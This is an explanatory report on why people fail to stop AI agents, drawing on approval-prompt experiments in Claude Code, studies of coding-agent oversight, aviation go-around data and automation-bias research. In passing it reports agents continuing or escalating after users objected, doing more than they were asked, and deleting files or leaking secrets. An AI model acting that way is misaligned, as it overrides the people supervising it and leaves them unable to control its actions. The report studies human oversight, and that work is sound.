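# Why people fail to stop AI agents, and which designs help them intervene

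## What is an overseer supposed to do, and what counts as failing to intervene?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by acting through software. It opens web pages, edits files, sends messages and runs commands, choosing each step based on the result of the last one. Human oversight means that a person, the overseer, supervises this work and can refuse an action or pause, redirect, take over or stop the work. The overseer may be the user who set the task or an employee whose job is to supervise the agent. Any of these steps by the overseer is an intervention, from refusing one action to shutting the agent down.

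Agents need this supervision because their mistakes can do direct damage. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an error in a chatbot's answer often stays on the screen as text, whereas the same error by an agent working in live software can delete a file or leak a secret. The European Union legally requires oversight for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *Article 14* of the AI Act requires providers to enable the people in charge to detect anomalies, override or reverse the system's output, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A law can guarantee that overseers have a stop button but not that they press it at the right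 moment, and they often approve harmful actions that they could have refused.

### The means of intervention

Suppose a programmer is using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has changed some code and is about to run the project's tests. In manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, the agent stops and shows the command, `npm test`, with a short description and a question about whether to proceed. A message like this, where the agent waits for a person to allow or refuse its next action, is an approval prompt. The programmer can answer yes, no, or yes with no further prompts for commands of this kind. Some prompts also offer a yes that switches the session to a mode where a classifier reviews actions instead of the programmer.

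Refusing is the simplest intervention, but its effect depends on whether the programmer gives a reason. If the programmer types one, the agent receives it and carries on working with the correction. A bare "No" in the main conversation ends the agent's turn. The programmer can also attach a comment to a "Yes", but the agent receives it only after the command has run. To change the command before it runs, the programmer has to refuse it and explain.

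Agents that operate a web browser give users more ways to intervene. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* says users can interrupt the agent, take over the browser or stop a task at any point. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, an outside record of the product's features, also lists pausing, stopping and handing control back and forth. For a related product, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* advises users to check the website, recipient and price before confirming an action, and to stop the task if the agent opens the wrong site.

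An overseer's last resort is to undo what the agent did, but some actions can't be undone this way. Claude Code saves the state of the code before each instruction from the user, so that the user can restore it later. But Anthropic warns that this covers only edits made with the agent's file-editing tools. If the agent deletes a file by running a command, restoring the saved state does not bring the file back.

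Some arrangements give a person none of these means. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, grades autonomy in five levels, from one where the user operates the agent to one where the user can only observe it. A user at that last level is not an overseer, even if they watch closely.

The choice of means matters because some disrupt the process more than others. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) describes a driver who halts an automatic parking manoeuvre while a group of small children walks past and then lets the car resume. Herrmann contrasts this with an emergency stop, which may require an awkward restart, and observes that people tend to avoid such a stop and let the process run. This observation is based on analysis and examples, not an experiment, but any account of missed interventions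 has to include the possibility that a person holds back because the only available control is too drastic.

### Notice, judge, decide, act

Suppose the coding agent, two hours into a session, proposes to delete a folder to free disk space, and the folder holds the only copy of a customer's data. To prevent the loss, the overseer has to notice which folder the command would delete, judge that deleting it would do harm, decide that her suspicion justifies a refusal, and refuse before the command runs. The deletion goes ahead if she fails at any of these steps.

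*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same sequence as a loop in which overseers monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. To monitor well, overseers need the relevant information to be available, and they must detect it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill and willingness, and the effort and drawbacks of intervening must be acceptable in the situation. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a philosophical analysis, treats willingness as a separate condition, so an overseer who understands the risk and has the power to stop it but will not make the effort does not count as effective.

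Reluctance is an overseer's tendency to require stronger grounds for intervening than the stakes justify. It can affect whether she decides to intervene and whether she acts on that decision in time. For example, a reluctant overseer might suspect that a folder matters but approve its deletion anyway, or decide to refuse but hesitate until it is too late.

Many missed interventions come from misjudging the agent's work rather than from reluctance to stop it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied a good deal. Urging these participants to be bolder would have changed little, since they did not think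 anything was wrong.

Overseers can also fail to stop an agent for reasons outside their control. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, classifies 695 cases. In 60 of them, the problem was visible but nobody had a real opportunity to stop the action before it took effect. In another 42, someone tried to stop the agent, override it or hand the matter to a person, but the attempt did not restore human control. In 25 of those 42, the agent carried on or went further after the user had objected.

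The steps are less separate in practice than in theory. Gaube and colleagues note that the perceived downsides of errors and interventions affect how overseers interpret what they see. Someone who dreads halting the work may therefore misjudge an odd command as harmless, and will then sincerely report having seen no problem.

### When is an intervention worth its cost?

An overseer is rarely certain that an action is harmful, so calling someone reluctant requires a standard for how much suspicion is enough. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, L the loss that stopping it would avert, and c the cost of stopping, which includes delay, effort and lost work. Intervening costs c in every case and saves L with probability p. It is therefore worthwhile when

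pL > c, or equivalently p > c/L.

The ratio c/L is the threshold. Medicine has long used the same reasoning to decide on treatment when a diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, which finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. If treating a healthy patient does harm H, and treating a sick one brings a net benefit B, that probability is H/(H + B). For an overseer, H is c, the harm from a needless stop, and B is L − c, the averted loss minus the harm from stopping, so the formula reduces to c/L. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

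Suppose stopping an action costs $5 and prevents a $1,000 loss if the action is harmful. The overseer should refuse if the chance that the action is harmful is above the threshold of 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

That calculation counts everybody's interests. The overseer may feel them differently. Refusing may bring a social cost k, such as the embarrassment of holding up colleagues over a false alarm, and the overseer may bear only a share s of the loss, with the rest falling on an employer or a customer. From where she sits, intervening pays only when p(sL) > c + k, and her threshold becomes

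(c + k)/(sL).

With k = 20 and s = 0.1, this is 25/100, or 25%. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a study. Every action with a chance of harm between 0.5% and 25% now goes ahead when it should not, even though the overseer who approves it has made no error about the facts.

A fair calculation should arguably include embarrassment. Counting both k and the whole loss in full gives a threshold of 25/1,000, or 2.5%. Including k therefore accounts for a fivefold rise in the threshold, and the remaining tenfold rise comes from the overseer's small share of the loss. Overseers can also be too quick to intervene. If managers blame an overseer for every accident but never for a delay, the overseer will feel almost none of c and will stop many actions that should have gone ahead.

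The threshold also depends on which controls the overseer has. If refusing a single command costs 5 but the only available control shuts the agent down and costs 100, the threshold rises from 0.5% to 10%, even for an overseer who isn't reluctant to intervene. An overseer who then allows an action with a 5% risk of harm has made the right choice with bad controls. An action with only a 0.1% chance of harm can still cause harm, so a single accident after an approval is weak evidence of reluctance. Researchers have to look at many decisions together.

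### Two error rates, and what produces them

An overseer can go wrong by approving harmful actions or by refusing acceptable ones. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden proposals that overseers approve, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of acceptable proposals that they approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the two together because an interface could lower the unsafe approval rate simply by making people reject everything, which would keep the agent from accomplishing anything.

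*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested permission rules that users write in advance. Among its first 94 participants, those who wrote such rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those in the human-in-the-loop condition. They also completed 3.8 points more of the actions that the task required (95% interval from zero to 7.6), so the completion figure alone would make the rules look like a mild improvement.

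Even together, the two rates don't explain why an overseer lets harmful actions through. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates two explanations: sensitivity and the response threshold. Sensitivity is the ability to tell harmful proposals from acceptable ones. The response threshold, or criterion, is how much evidence of a problem a person needs before refusing. Sensitivity reflects the noticing and judging steps, and the response threshold reflects the deciding step. An overseer is reluctant when their response threshold is too high for the stakes.

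Researchers calculate both from the same two rates. Let H be the share of harmful proposals that the overseer refuses and F the share of acceptable ones refused, and let z convert a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Then, in the form that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives,

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

response threshold = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A sensitivity of zero means guessing. A response threshold above zero means a leaning towards approval, and one below zero a leaning towards refusal.

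An experiment by Hossain and colleagues shows what separating sensitivity from threshold adds. They gave 80 volunteers 12 proposals each, half of which violated the user's instructions, and assigned 20 people to each of four approval prompts. The first prompt briefly described the action. The second added the action's exact details, and the third added the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. The fourth reorganized the same facts around the combined consequence. The approval rates below come from the paper, and the sensitivity and threshold figures come from applying the formulas to its pooled counts.

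| Approval prompt | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Sensitivity | Response threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| With instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

People with the fuller prompts distinguished harmful proposals from acceptable ones more reliably. They also refused more readily, which is why the approval rate for legitimate proposals slipped as the rate for unsafe ones fell. Few people saw each prompt, so the differences between neighbouring rows are uncertain, and for the last two rows the study's 95% interval is consistent with no effect on unsafe approvals.

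Measuring overall accuracy can miss such a shift entirely. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people who received AI recommendations were about as accurate as people in the other conditions, but they reached conclusions on less evidence, and expertise in the field did not prevent this.

Where the response threshold ought to lie depends on how common harmful proposals are. Before looking at a proposal, an overseer already has some expectation about it, and the evidence has to move that expectation past c/L. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the general formula for the required strength of evidence, which in the present notation is

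(chance of acceptable ÷ chance of harmful) × c/(L − c).

If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, and c and L are still 5 and 1,000, the required strength of evidence is about 5, so the overseer should refuse on seeing something five times as likely to accompany a harmful action as an acceptable one. The reluctant overseer with the 25% threshold would wait for evidence 333 times as likely. If half of all proposals are harmful, as in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the required strength drops to about 0.005, and an overseer with those stakes should refuse unless the evidence of harmlessness is very strong. Approval rates from such an experiment therefore do not apply directly to a programmer who has seen hundreds of harmless test commands in a row.

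## How often do overseers let a harmful action through, and do they notice it?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the most direct measurement of how often overseers approve harmful actions, an experiment on approval prompts in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an environment set up for the purpose. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

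Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and 910 approved it, an unsafe approval rate of 86.4%. The margin of error is about two percentage points either way. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

Anthropic compared the testers with Claude Code's automated reviewer, a classifier that allows or blocks actions in place of a person. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. These figures imply that both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. Adding the testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

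Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on the results, points out that the reviewer would still have let 11% of the commands through, but accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them behave safely. A bigger gap in the comparison is that the published results do not show how often either side would block harmless commands. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it released the figures to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default.

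### What the experiment leaves open

The missing approval rate also makes it hard to tell whether refusals fell from 17% to 5% because testers became inattentive or because they grew more reluctant to refuse. Anthropic reports that people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate throughout, their sensitivity would have dropped from about 0.9 to 0.2, and late in a session they could barely have told a dangerous command from a safe one. If their refusals of harmless prompts also fell, from 3% to 0.5%, their sensitivity would have stayed at about 0.9 and only their threshold for refusing would have risen.

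The fall in refusals may also partly reflect which testers reached the fiftieth prompt. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, or how many testers saw it late. If people who click quickly get through more prompts and refuse less often, the refusal rate would be lower among testers who saw the command late, even if nobody's attention had declined.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show how consistent people are. The 13.6% refusal rate could mean that about one tester in seven would catch every dangerous command and the rest would catch none, or that every tester had the same one-in-seven chance of catching any given command. Choosing overseers carefully would help only in the first case.

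The testers were also not working on their own projects, which probably made them more permissive than they would be with their own code. They had almost nothing to lose if they approved deleting a stranger's test files, and could reasonably assume that an experimental environment contained nothing valuable. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more cautious.

Some evidence from real work suggests that manual approval lets serious harm through. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and used a model to grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm at the level of deleting rows from a live database, without an explicit request, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with an automated reviewer. Sessions were not randomly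 assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The percentages also leave out every harmful proposal that a user refused, so they are not unsafe approval rates.

Anthropic reports only whether each tester approved or refused, so we can't tell whether a tester who approved had not read the command, had read it and thought it harmless, or had felt uneasy but clicked "yes" anyway.

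### Confident approval of hidden defects

*Looks Fine to Me*, the experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent, comes closer to separating these cases because it recorded what participants did before accepting the agent's work. Each participant had six short programming tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two, made an error that caused the supplied checks to fail in another two, and introduced a silent defect that passed the checks in the remaining two. A comment explained the problem when the checks failed. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

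One task was to write a program that calculates a customer's balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, and a test with cancelled charges would not. But entering a charge with an equal refund would show a balance above zero, which is obviously wrong.

Participants resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and in 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Between rounds they saw how their first three solutions had done, and one later said that a failure had made them suspect a trap in the questions. About nine in ten ran some check of their own in both rounds, but they were better at recognising the defects in the second. The first-round figure is probably the better guide to ordinary work, because overseers have not usually just learned that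 they missed something. Even that figure depends heavily on the defects chosen, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

Participants who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence on these tasks barely changed after the feedback, from 4.17 to 4.09. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. They also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught it, compared with 5.8 minutes where they didn't. So participants had some sense that they had checked less than usual, but they did not conclude that the code was more likely to be wrong.

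Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Overseers may be more alert just after a visible failure, then relax once a task goes right. When a silent defect came straight after a task with failed checks, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and *Looks Fine to Me* treats the result as suggestive. Overall, participants did about as well on silent defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%).

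### Deciding not to look

Some overseers know they are not checking. Before its experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and one described accepting work unread as "more of a discipline problem" than an awareness problem. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found the same habit in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. The survey asked how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. The types included running destructive commands, changing live systems and reading files that contain secrets.

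Overall, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The rate was similar for those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote (64 of 105, or 61%) and for the rest (65 of 97, or 67%), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

This makes sense because code is easier to check than an approval prompt. A developer can reread code whenever they like, and it stays in the project until somebody changes it. To answer an approval prompt, they have to predict, in the middle of other work, the effect of an action that hasn't happened yet and may leave no trace in the code. For example, an agent could read a password file, send it elsewhere, and still produce a flawless program.

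Developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to report approving actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure somebody, also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action. The survey was done at a single point in time, so it can't show whether knowing about the problems made developers less careful. But the results do count against the idea that overseers approve actions without close review because nobody has told them about the risk.

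Developers often intervened. When Wu and colleagues asked why, 65% cited the agent misunderstanding the task or heading in the wrong direction, 51% cited it changing more than they had asked for, and 34% cited a risky or destructive command. This may only mean that agents misunderstand tasks more often than they propose something dangerous. Still, overseers get most of their practice at noticing that work has gone off course, which is a different skill from recognizing that a command would do damage.

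The survey relies on what people remember and are willing to admit, and the habit it measures is not always a mistake. If an agent asks to run the same test command for the fortieth time, reading it closely may not be worth the time. But half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, which looks more like reluctance.

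### When the rules say stop

To isolate reluctance, researchers need a setting where people can see the problem and know what they should do. Landing an airliner comes close. An approach is unstable if the aircraft is below a set height and is still too fast, sinking too quickly, off its flight path or not yet configured for landing. Common limits are 20 knots above the reference landing speed and a descent rate of 1,000 feet per minute. If an approach breaks even one limit, most airlines require a go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing, climbs away and tries again. The airline has set the threshold in advance, and the pilots' instruments show much of what they need to apply it.

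Flight crews rarely abandon a landing and go around when their approach is unstable. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, puts unstable approaches at 3.5% to 4% of the total and found that crews continue 95% to 97% of them to landing. Out of 1,000 approaches, then, crews abandon one or two of the roughly 35 to 40 that are unstable. The report also cites a study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which aircraft leave the runway during landing or take-off. The study concluded that a go-around could have prevented 83% of them.

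The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around (ALG) Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team (JSAIT)* (2022) used later flight recordings and safety reports, from the United States between 2015 and 2018, and found that still only 3% of unstable approaches led to a go-around. The figure rose to 16% for approaches it classed as egregious, so crews do respond to severity, but they continued 84% of those approaches.

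Reluctance does not explain the whole 97%. Go-arounds carry risks too, and flight crews report that one in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Pilots also regard the criteria as unrealistic, and Blajev and Curtis accept that the existing guidance may demand go-arounds from approaches with very little risk. In terms of the threshold c/L, c is substantial and the expected loss is sometimes small, so some crews who break the rule are probably making the right decision.

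A survey of 2,340 pilots in the same report provides better evidence on reluctance. Pilots who had experienced both a go-around and an unstable landing in the past five years were randomly assigned to recall one or the other. Random assignment controls for lasting differences between cautious and bold pilots, but the two kinds of flight may still have differed in other ways.

Many of the pilots who continued had clearly noticed that something was wrong. Of those randomly assigned to recall an unstable landing, 46% said they had discussed a go-around, as did 41% of pilots who had flown only unstable landings in that period. In the randomly assigned group, 69% reported actively considering or discussing a deviation from the flight path, compared with 81% of pilots recalling a go-around. Pilots recalling a go-around and those recalling an unstable landing differed more in how dangerous they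 thought the instability was. On a six-point scale of how risky and unmanageable it seemed, the first group averaged 4.20 and the second 2.36.

Part of that difference may reflect real conditions, since the unstable landings more often took place in clear weather and less often involved wind shear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction. Yet pilots who had continued tended to regret it, even though most of their landings had been normal. They averaged 4.15 out of 6 on the statement that they should not have made the decision they did, compared with 1.43 for pilots who had gone around. The pilots who continued had seen the problem and judged it manageable, but later thought they had needed too much persuading to go around.

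Fear of the employer doesn't explain much of why pilots continue unstable approaches. Only 3% to 7% of pilots said their company reprimanded crews for go-arounds, while almost half said it reprimanded them for unstable approaches. Pilots who continued reported slightly more pressure from colleagues to land, but even they rated it a weak influence (1.81 on a four-point scale). A colleague who speaks up may matter more. Of the pilots who went around, 56% recalled someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who continued.

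Compliance also varies greatly between airlines. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team could not explain the variation, but a couple of airlines told the Flight Safety Foundation's project that their crews go around nearly every time the policy requires it. Continuing an unstable approach is therefore not inevitable.

The comparison with AI agents is limited because many of these pilots were flying manually when the approach became unstable, so calling off the landing meant abandoning their own work rather than stopping a machine's. They were also recalling events from about three years earlier, on average. Still, the aviation data show that an explicit threshold is not enough to make people act on it.

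### Missing events and following wrong advice

Older research on automation bias shows people failing at an earlier point. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system, or to assume all is well when it gives no warning, without checking other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the original experiments in 1999, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented it to the industry as a warning about cockpit design.

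In an experiment described in *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. When the aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered its red zone, they had to press the correct button. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

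The aid did not announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. On another six occasions, the aid gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average (65%). Almost a quarter of them followed it all six times.

These students thought the aid was less reliable than it was, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Overall, they responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the group without the aid. An aid like this improves average performance but concentrates the remaining errors in the cases where it fails, which are the cases an overseer is there to catch.

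In a follow-up with 144 students, pairs missed as many events and followed as much bad advice as people working alone. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each recommendation made no difference either. Teaching students about automation bias reduced the number of wrong recommendations they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce the number of events they missed.

People who followed advice that the gauges contradicted might have read the gauges and trusted the computer more, or they might never have looked. To find out, Skitka gave 200 other students written scenarios that showed the computer's recommendation and the gauge readings side by side and stated how reliable each was. These students showed no preference for the computer and tended to follow whichever source was more reliable. This suggests that people in the simulator had acted without checking the gauges, although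 choosing an answer on paper is much easier than reading gauges while steering.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, one participant ran the supplied checks and, when they passed, assumed that the solution was correct. Much like the students when the aid failed to announce an event, this participant took the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing was wrong.

### How much is noticing and how much is acting?

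Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* let 43 defects through. In 29 cases, they ran only the compulsory checks or something generic, such as the supplied example. In 5, they tested for a plausible problem unrelated to the defect. In another 5, they produced a result that exposed the defect but misread it. In the other 4, they recognised the defect but did not fix it, though in some of these they may have tried and failed rather than been reluctant to act.

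The other studies allow only rougher estimates. In the table, people who misjudged the evidence count as having failed to recognise the problem, and pilots who discussed a go-around count as having recognised it.

| Evidence | Failures before the person recognised a problem | Failures afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| *Looks Fine to Me*, silent defects | 39 of 43 (91%) | 4 of 43 (9%) |
| Skitka, events with no announcement | Nearly all | Very few |
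| Skitka, wrong recommendations followed | Probably most | Probably few |
| Blajev and Curtis, unstable landings that pilots recalled | At most 54–59% | At least 41–46% |
| Anthropic, one dangerous command | Unknown | Unknown |

The split depends a great deal on how visible the problem is. When a defect is hidden, few people get as far as deciding whether to stop, so there is little chance to observe reluctance. When explicit limits or flight instruments reveal the problem, many more people reach that decision. Even among the pilots, the right-hand column only partly reflects reluctance to make a stop they believed was necessary, because most of those who continued rated the danger as low.

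Anthropic's experiment is harder to classify. The dangerous command was on the screen, but in a format that testers had already approved many times. To refuse it, testers only had to press a different key, and they had no colleague waiting and no project of their own at risk. Since they had so little to lose by refusing, most of the 910 approvals were probably failures to read or think about the command, though this is an inference from the design that the experiment did not test. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues fit neither column well, since many had decided in advance not to look closely. An overseer who does that will never notice the dangerous command, but the cause is a decision to put less effort into checking.

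People also don't seem to dislike stopping things in general. In two of Skitka's written scenarios, one source reported a fault that called for stopping a car or shutting down a nuclear reactor, and the other reported that all was well. Students leaned towards stopping, sometimes even when the source reporting the fault was the less reliable one. They leaned more strongly towards shutting down the reactor if ignoring a real fault could release radiation. They preferred to stop the car in a safe neighbourhood, but not when stopping meant pulling over at night in an unsafe part of town.

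## What does it cost to intervene, and does making it cheaper help?

In hypothetical scenarios, Skitka's students were quick to stop a machine, but less so when stopping would have left them in an unsafe part of town. An overseer who stops an AI agent is rarely in danger, but she has to work out what the agent is doing. She may also lose the progress it has made, interrupt her own work, finish the job by hand and explain the delay. All of this counts toward c in the threshold for intervening. When c is high, letting a doubtful action through can be a sensible choice, and lowering c would help more than making the overseer bolder.

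In two interview studies, overseers describe these burdens. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at one large technology company. A year later, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Both studies rely on what people say about their own habits, and neither measured the time or money that intervening takes.

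### Checking, restarting and taking over

An overseer has to understand an agent's work before she can object to it. The developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues found this hard with code they had not written. One wanted to make a change as small as a font size and spent a long time working out how the code fitted together. Another compared understanding such code to reading somebody else's handwriting.

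Each time a developer asks the agent to fix a fault, they also have to review all the code again, because the agent may have changed other parts of it. This extra work gives developers a reason to let small defects go.

To reduce this effort, developers judged the agent's plan instead of its work, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed. When the work was unfamiliar, some simply trusted the agent. These shortcuts save time because the developer examines something other than the work itself, but they fail when what the developer examines looks fine and the work is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, for example, silent defects passed every supplied check.

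Deadlines make people less willing to do the same checks. One person told Salerno and colleagues that if they had three hours left to deliver something, they would test the result and ship it without reading any of the code. Another said they often approved requests without much thought because they were in a rush. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skimmed or skipped the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Of the 107 respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default.

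Approval prompts also pull people away from other work. One interviewee complained of having to click something every 10 seconds, which defeated the purpose of using an agent to go faster. Another, who read each request before answering, found the routine exhausting. The developers in the earlier study mostly avoided such interruptions by giving agents small tasks and checking the results afterwards, and they rarely watched an agent while it worked. The burden of switching tasks is therefore a plausible reason for missed interventions, but we can't tell from these interviews how large it is or how many harmful actions get through because of it.

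Lost progress is a bigger concern when correcting an agent means restarting it. One developer in Dhanorkar's study had tried to redirect straying agents by giving them the right context, but they did not get back on track. The developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and begin again. Only the good part of the abandoned work is a loss, but an overseer often can't tell which part that is. The potential loss grows the longer the agent runs. Another developer reported that agents became more likely to do things nobody had asked for after 30 minutes to an hour, so the potential loss and the need to stop the agent may grow together. Agents have improved a great deal since mid-2025, but they also run for longer, which leaves more work to lose.

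Some actions are easy to take over. One interviewee in the later study preferred to delete files without the agent's help, and another would probably do the same when changing system settings. Taking over a half-finished program is much harder, especially when the work is unfamiliar. One developer had used an agent to ship a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought it looked right, but they would have had to learn Go before they could finish the feature without the agent.

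### Blame, and the accident that nobody sees

David Woods, who studies how organisations manage risk, calls stopping work for safety's sake a "sacrifice decision". Someone gives up production, which is urgent and easy to measure, to reduce a danger for which the evidence is still unclear. If the decision prevents an accident, everyone can see the delay but not the accident it prevented.

This makes good overseers look overcautious. Suppose again that stopping an action costs $5 and averts a $1,000 loss if the action is harmful. An overseer who stops 100 actions, each with a 1% chance of harm, spends $500 and averts an average of $1,000 in losses. Her stops were worthwhile overall, but about 99 of them were needless, and the useful one looks like the rest. A manager who counts delays will conclude that she should stop fewer actions.

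With AI agents, unlike in many other settings, people can sometimes find out whether stopping an action prevented an accident. A refused command can leave a record, so somebody could later check what it would have deleted, or run it on a copy of the system. But few people will do that work for a command that never ran.

There is little direct evidence that overseers of AI agents hold back for fear of blame. People in both interview studies mention deadlines and tedium, but they don't describe being reprimanded for a needless stop. Few pilots in the aviation survey reported company reprimands for go-arounds either, but pilots can cite the written rule on unstable approaches, while a developer who halts an agent on a hunch has to defend her own judgement. Deadlines may also discourage people from stopping an agent even when nobody would blame them, since the person who stops it is often the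 one who has to deliver late.

### Do people check more when checking is cheap?

The clearest evidence that people respond to the effort of checking comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which reports five studies with a total of 731 people. Each participant saw mazes with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested which one was correct. About one suggestion in five was wrong. Participants could solve the maze themselves, check the suggestion or simply accept it. The main measure was overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, which is closely related to the unsafe approval rate.

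The experimenters varied how much effort it took to check the AI's answer. They used small, medium and large mazes (10, 25 and 50 squares across) and changed how the AI explained its answer. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. A third group received the route as a list of words, such as "left, up, right", and had to trace it themselves.

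The table reports model estimates, which appear to be changes in log-odds. If so, an estimate of −1.74 means the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion fell to a little under a fifth of what they had been.

| What changed | Maze | Change in acceptance of wrong suggestions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of small, no route shown | – | +3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| Highlighted route instead of none | Small | −0.16 (−2.17 to 1.68) |
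| Highlighted route instead of none | Medium | −0.92 (−2.08 to 0.31) |
| Highlighted route instead of none | Large | −1.74 (−2.76 to −0.89) |
| Highlighted route instead of written | Medium | −1.63 (−2.78 to −0.56) |
| Highlighted route instead of written | Large | −1.63 (−2.57 to −0.69) |
| Bonus of $0.50 per correct maze instead of $0.01 | Large | −0.93 (−1.46 to −0.41) |

People accepted far more wrong suggestions when the maze was too big to solve quickly. The benefit of showing the route depended on how much effort it saved. Highlighting the route made no clear difference on small mazes, which were already easy to solve, but it helped on large ones, where following a line was much less work than searching for a way out. A written route with the same information did no better than no route.

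In a small follow-up, the part of the route beyond the illegal wall crossing appeared in blue. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. Each saw only about three wrong suggestions, so the result is based on roughly 45 decisions, but it suggests that people seldom accept an error once it is obvious.

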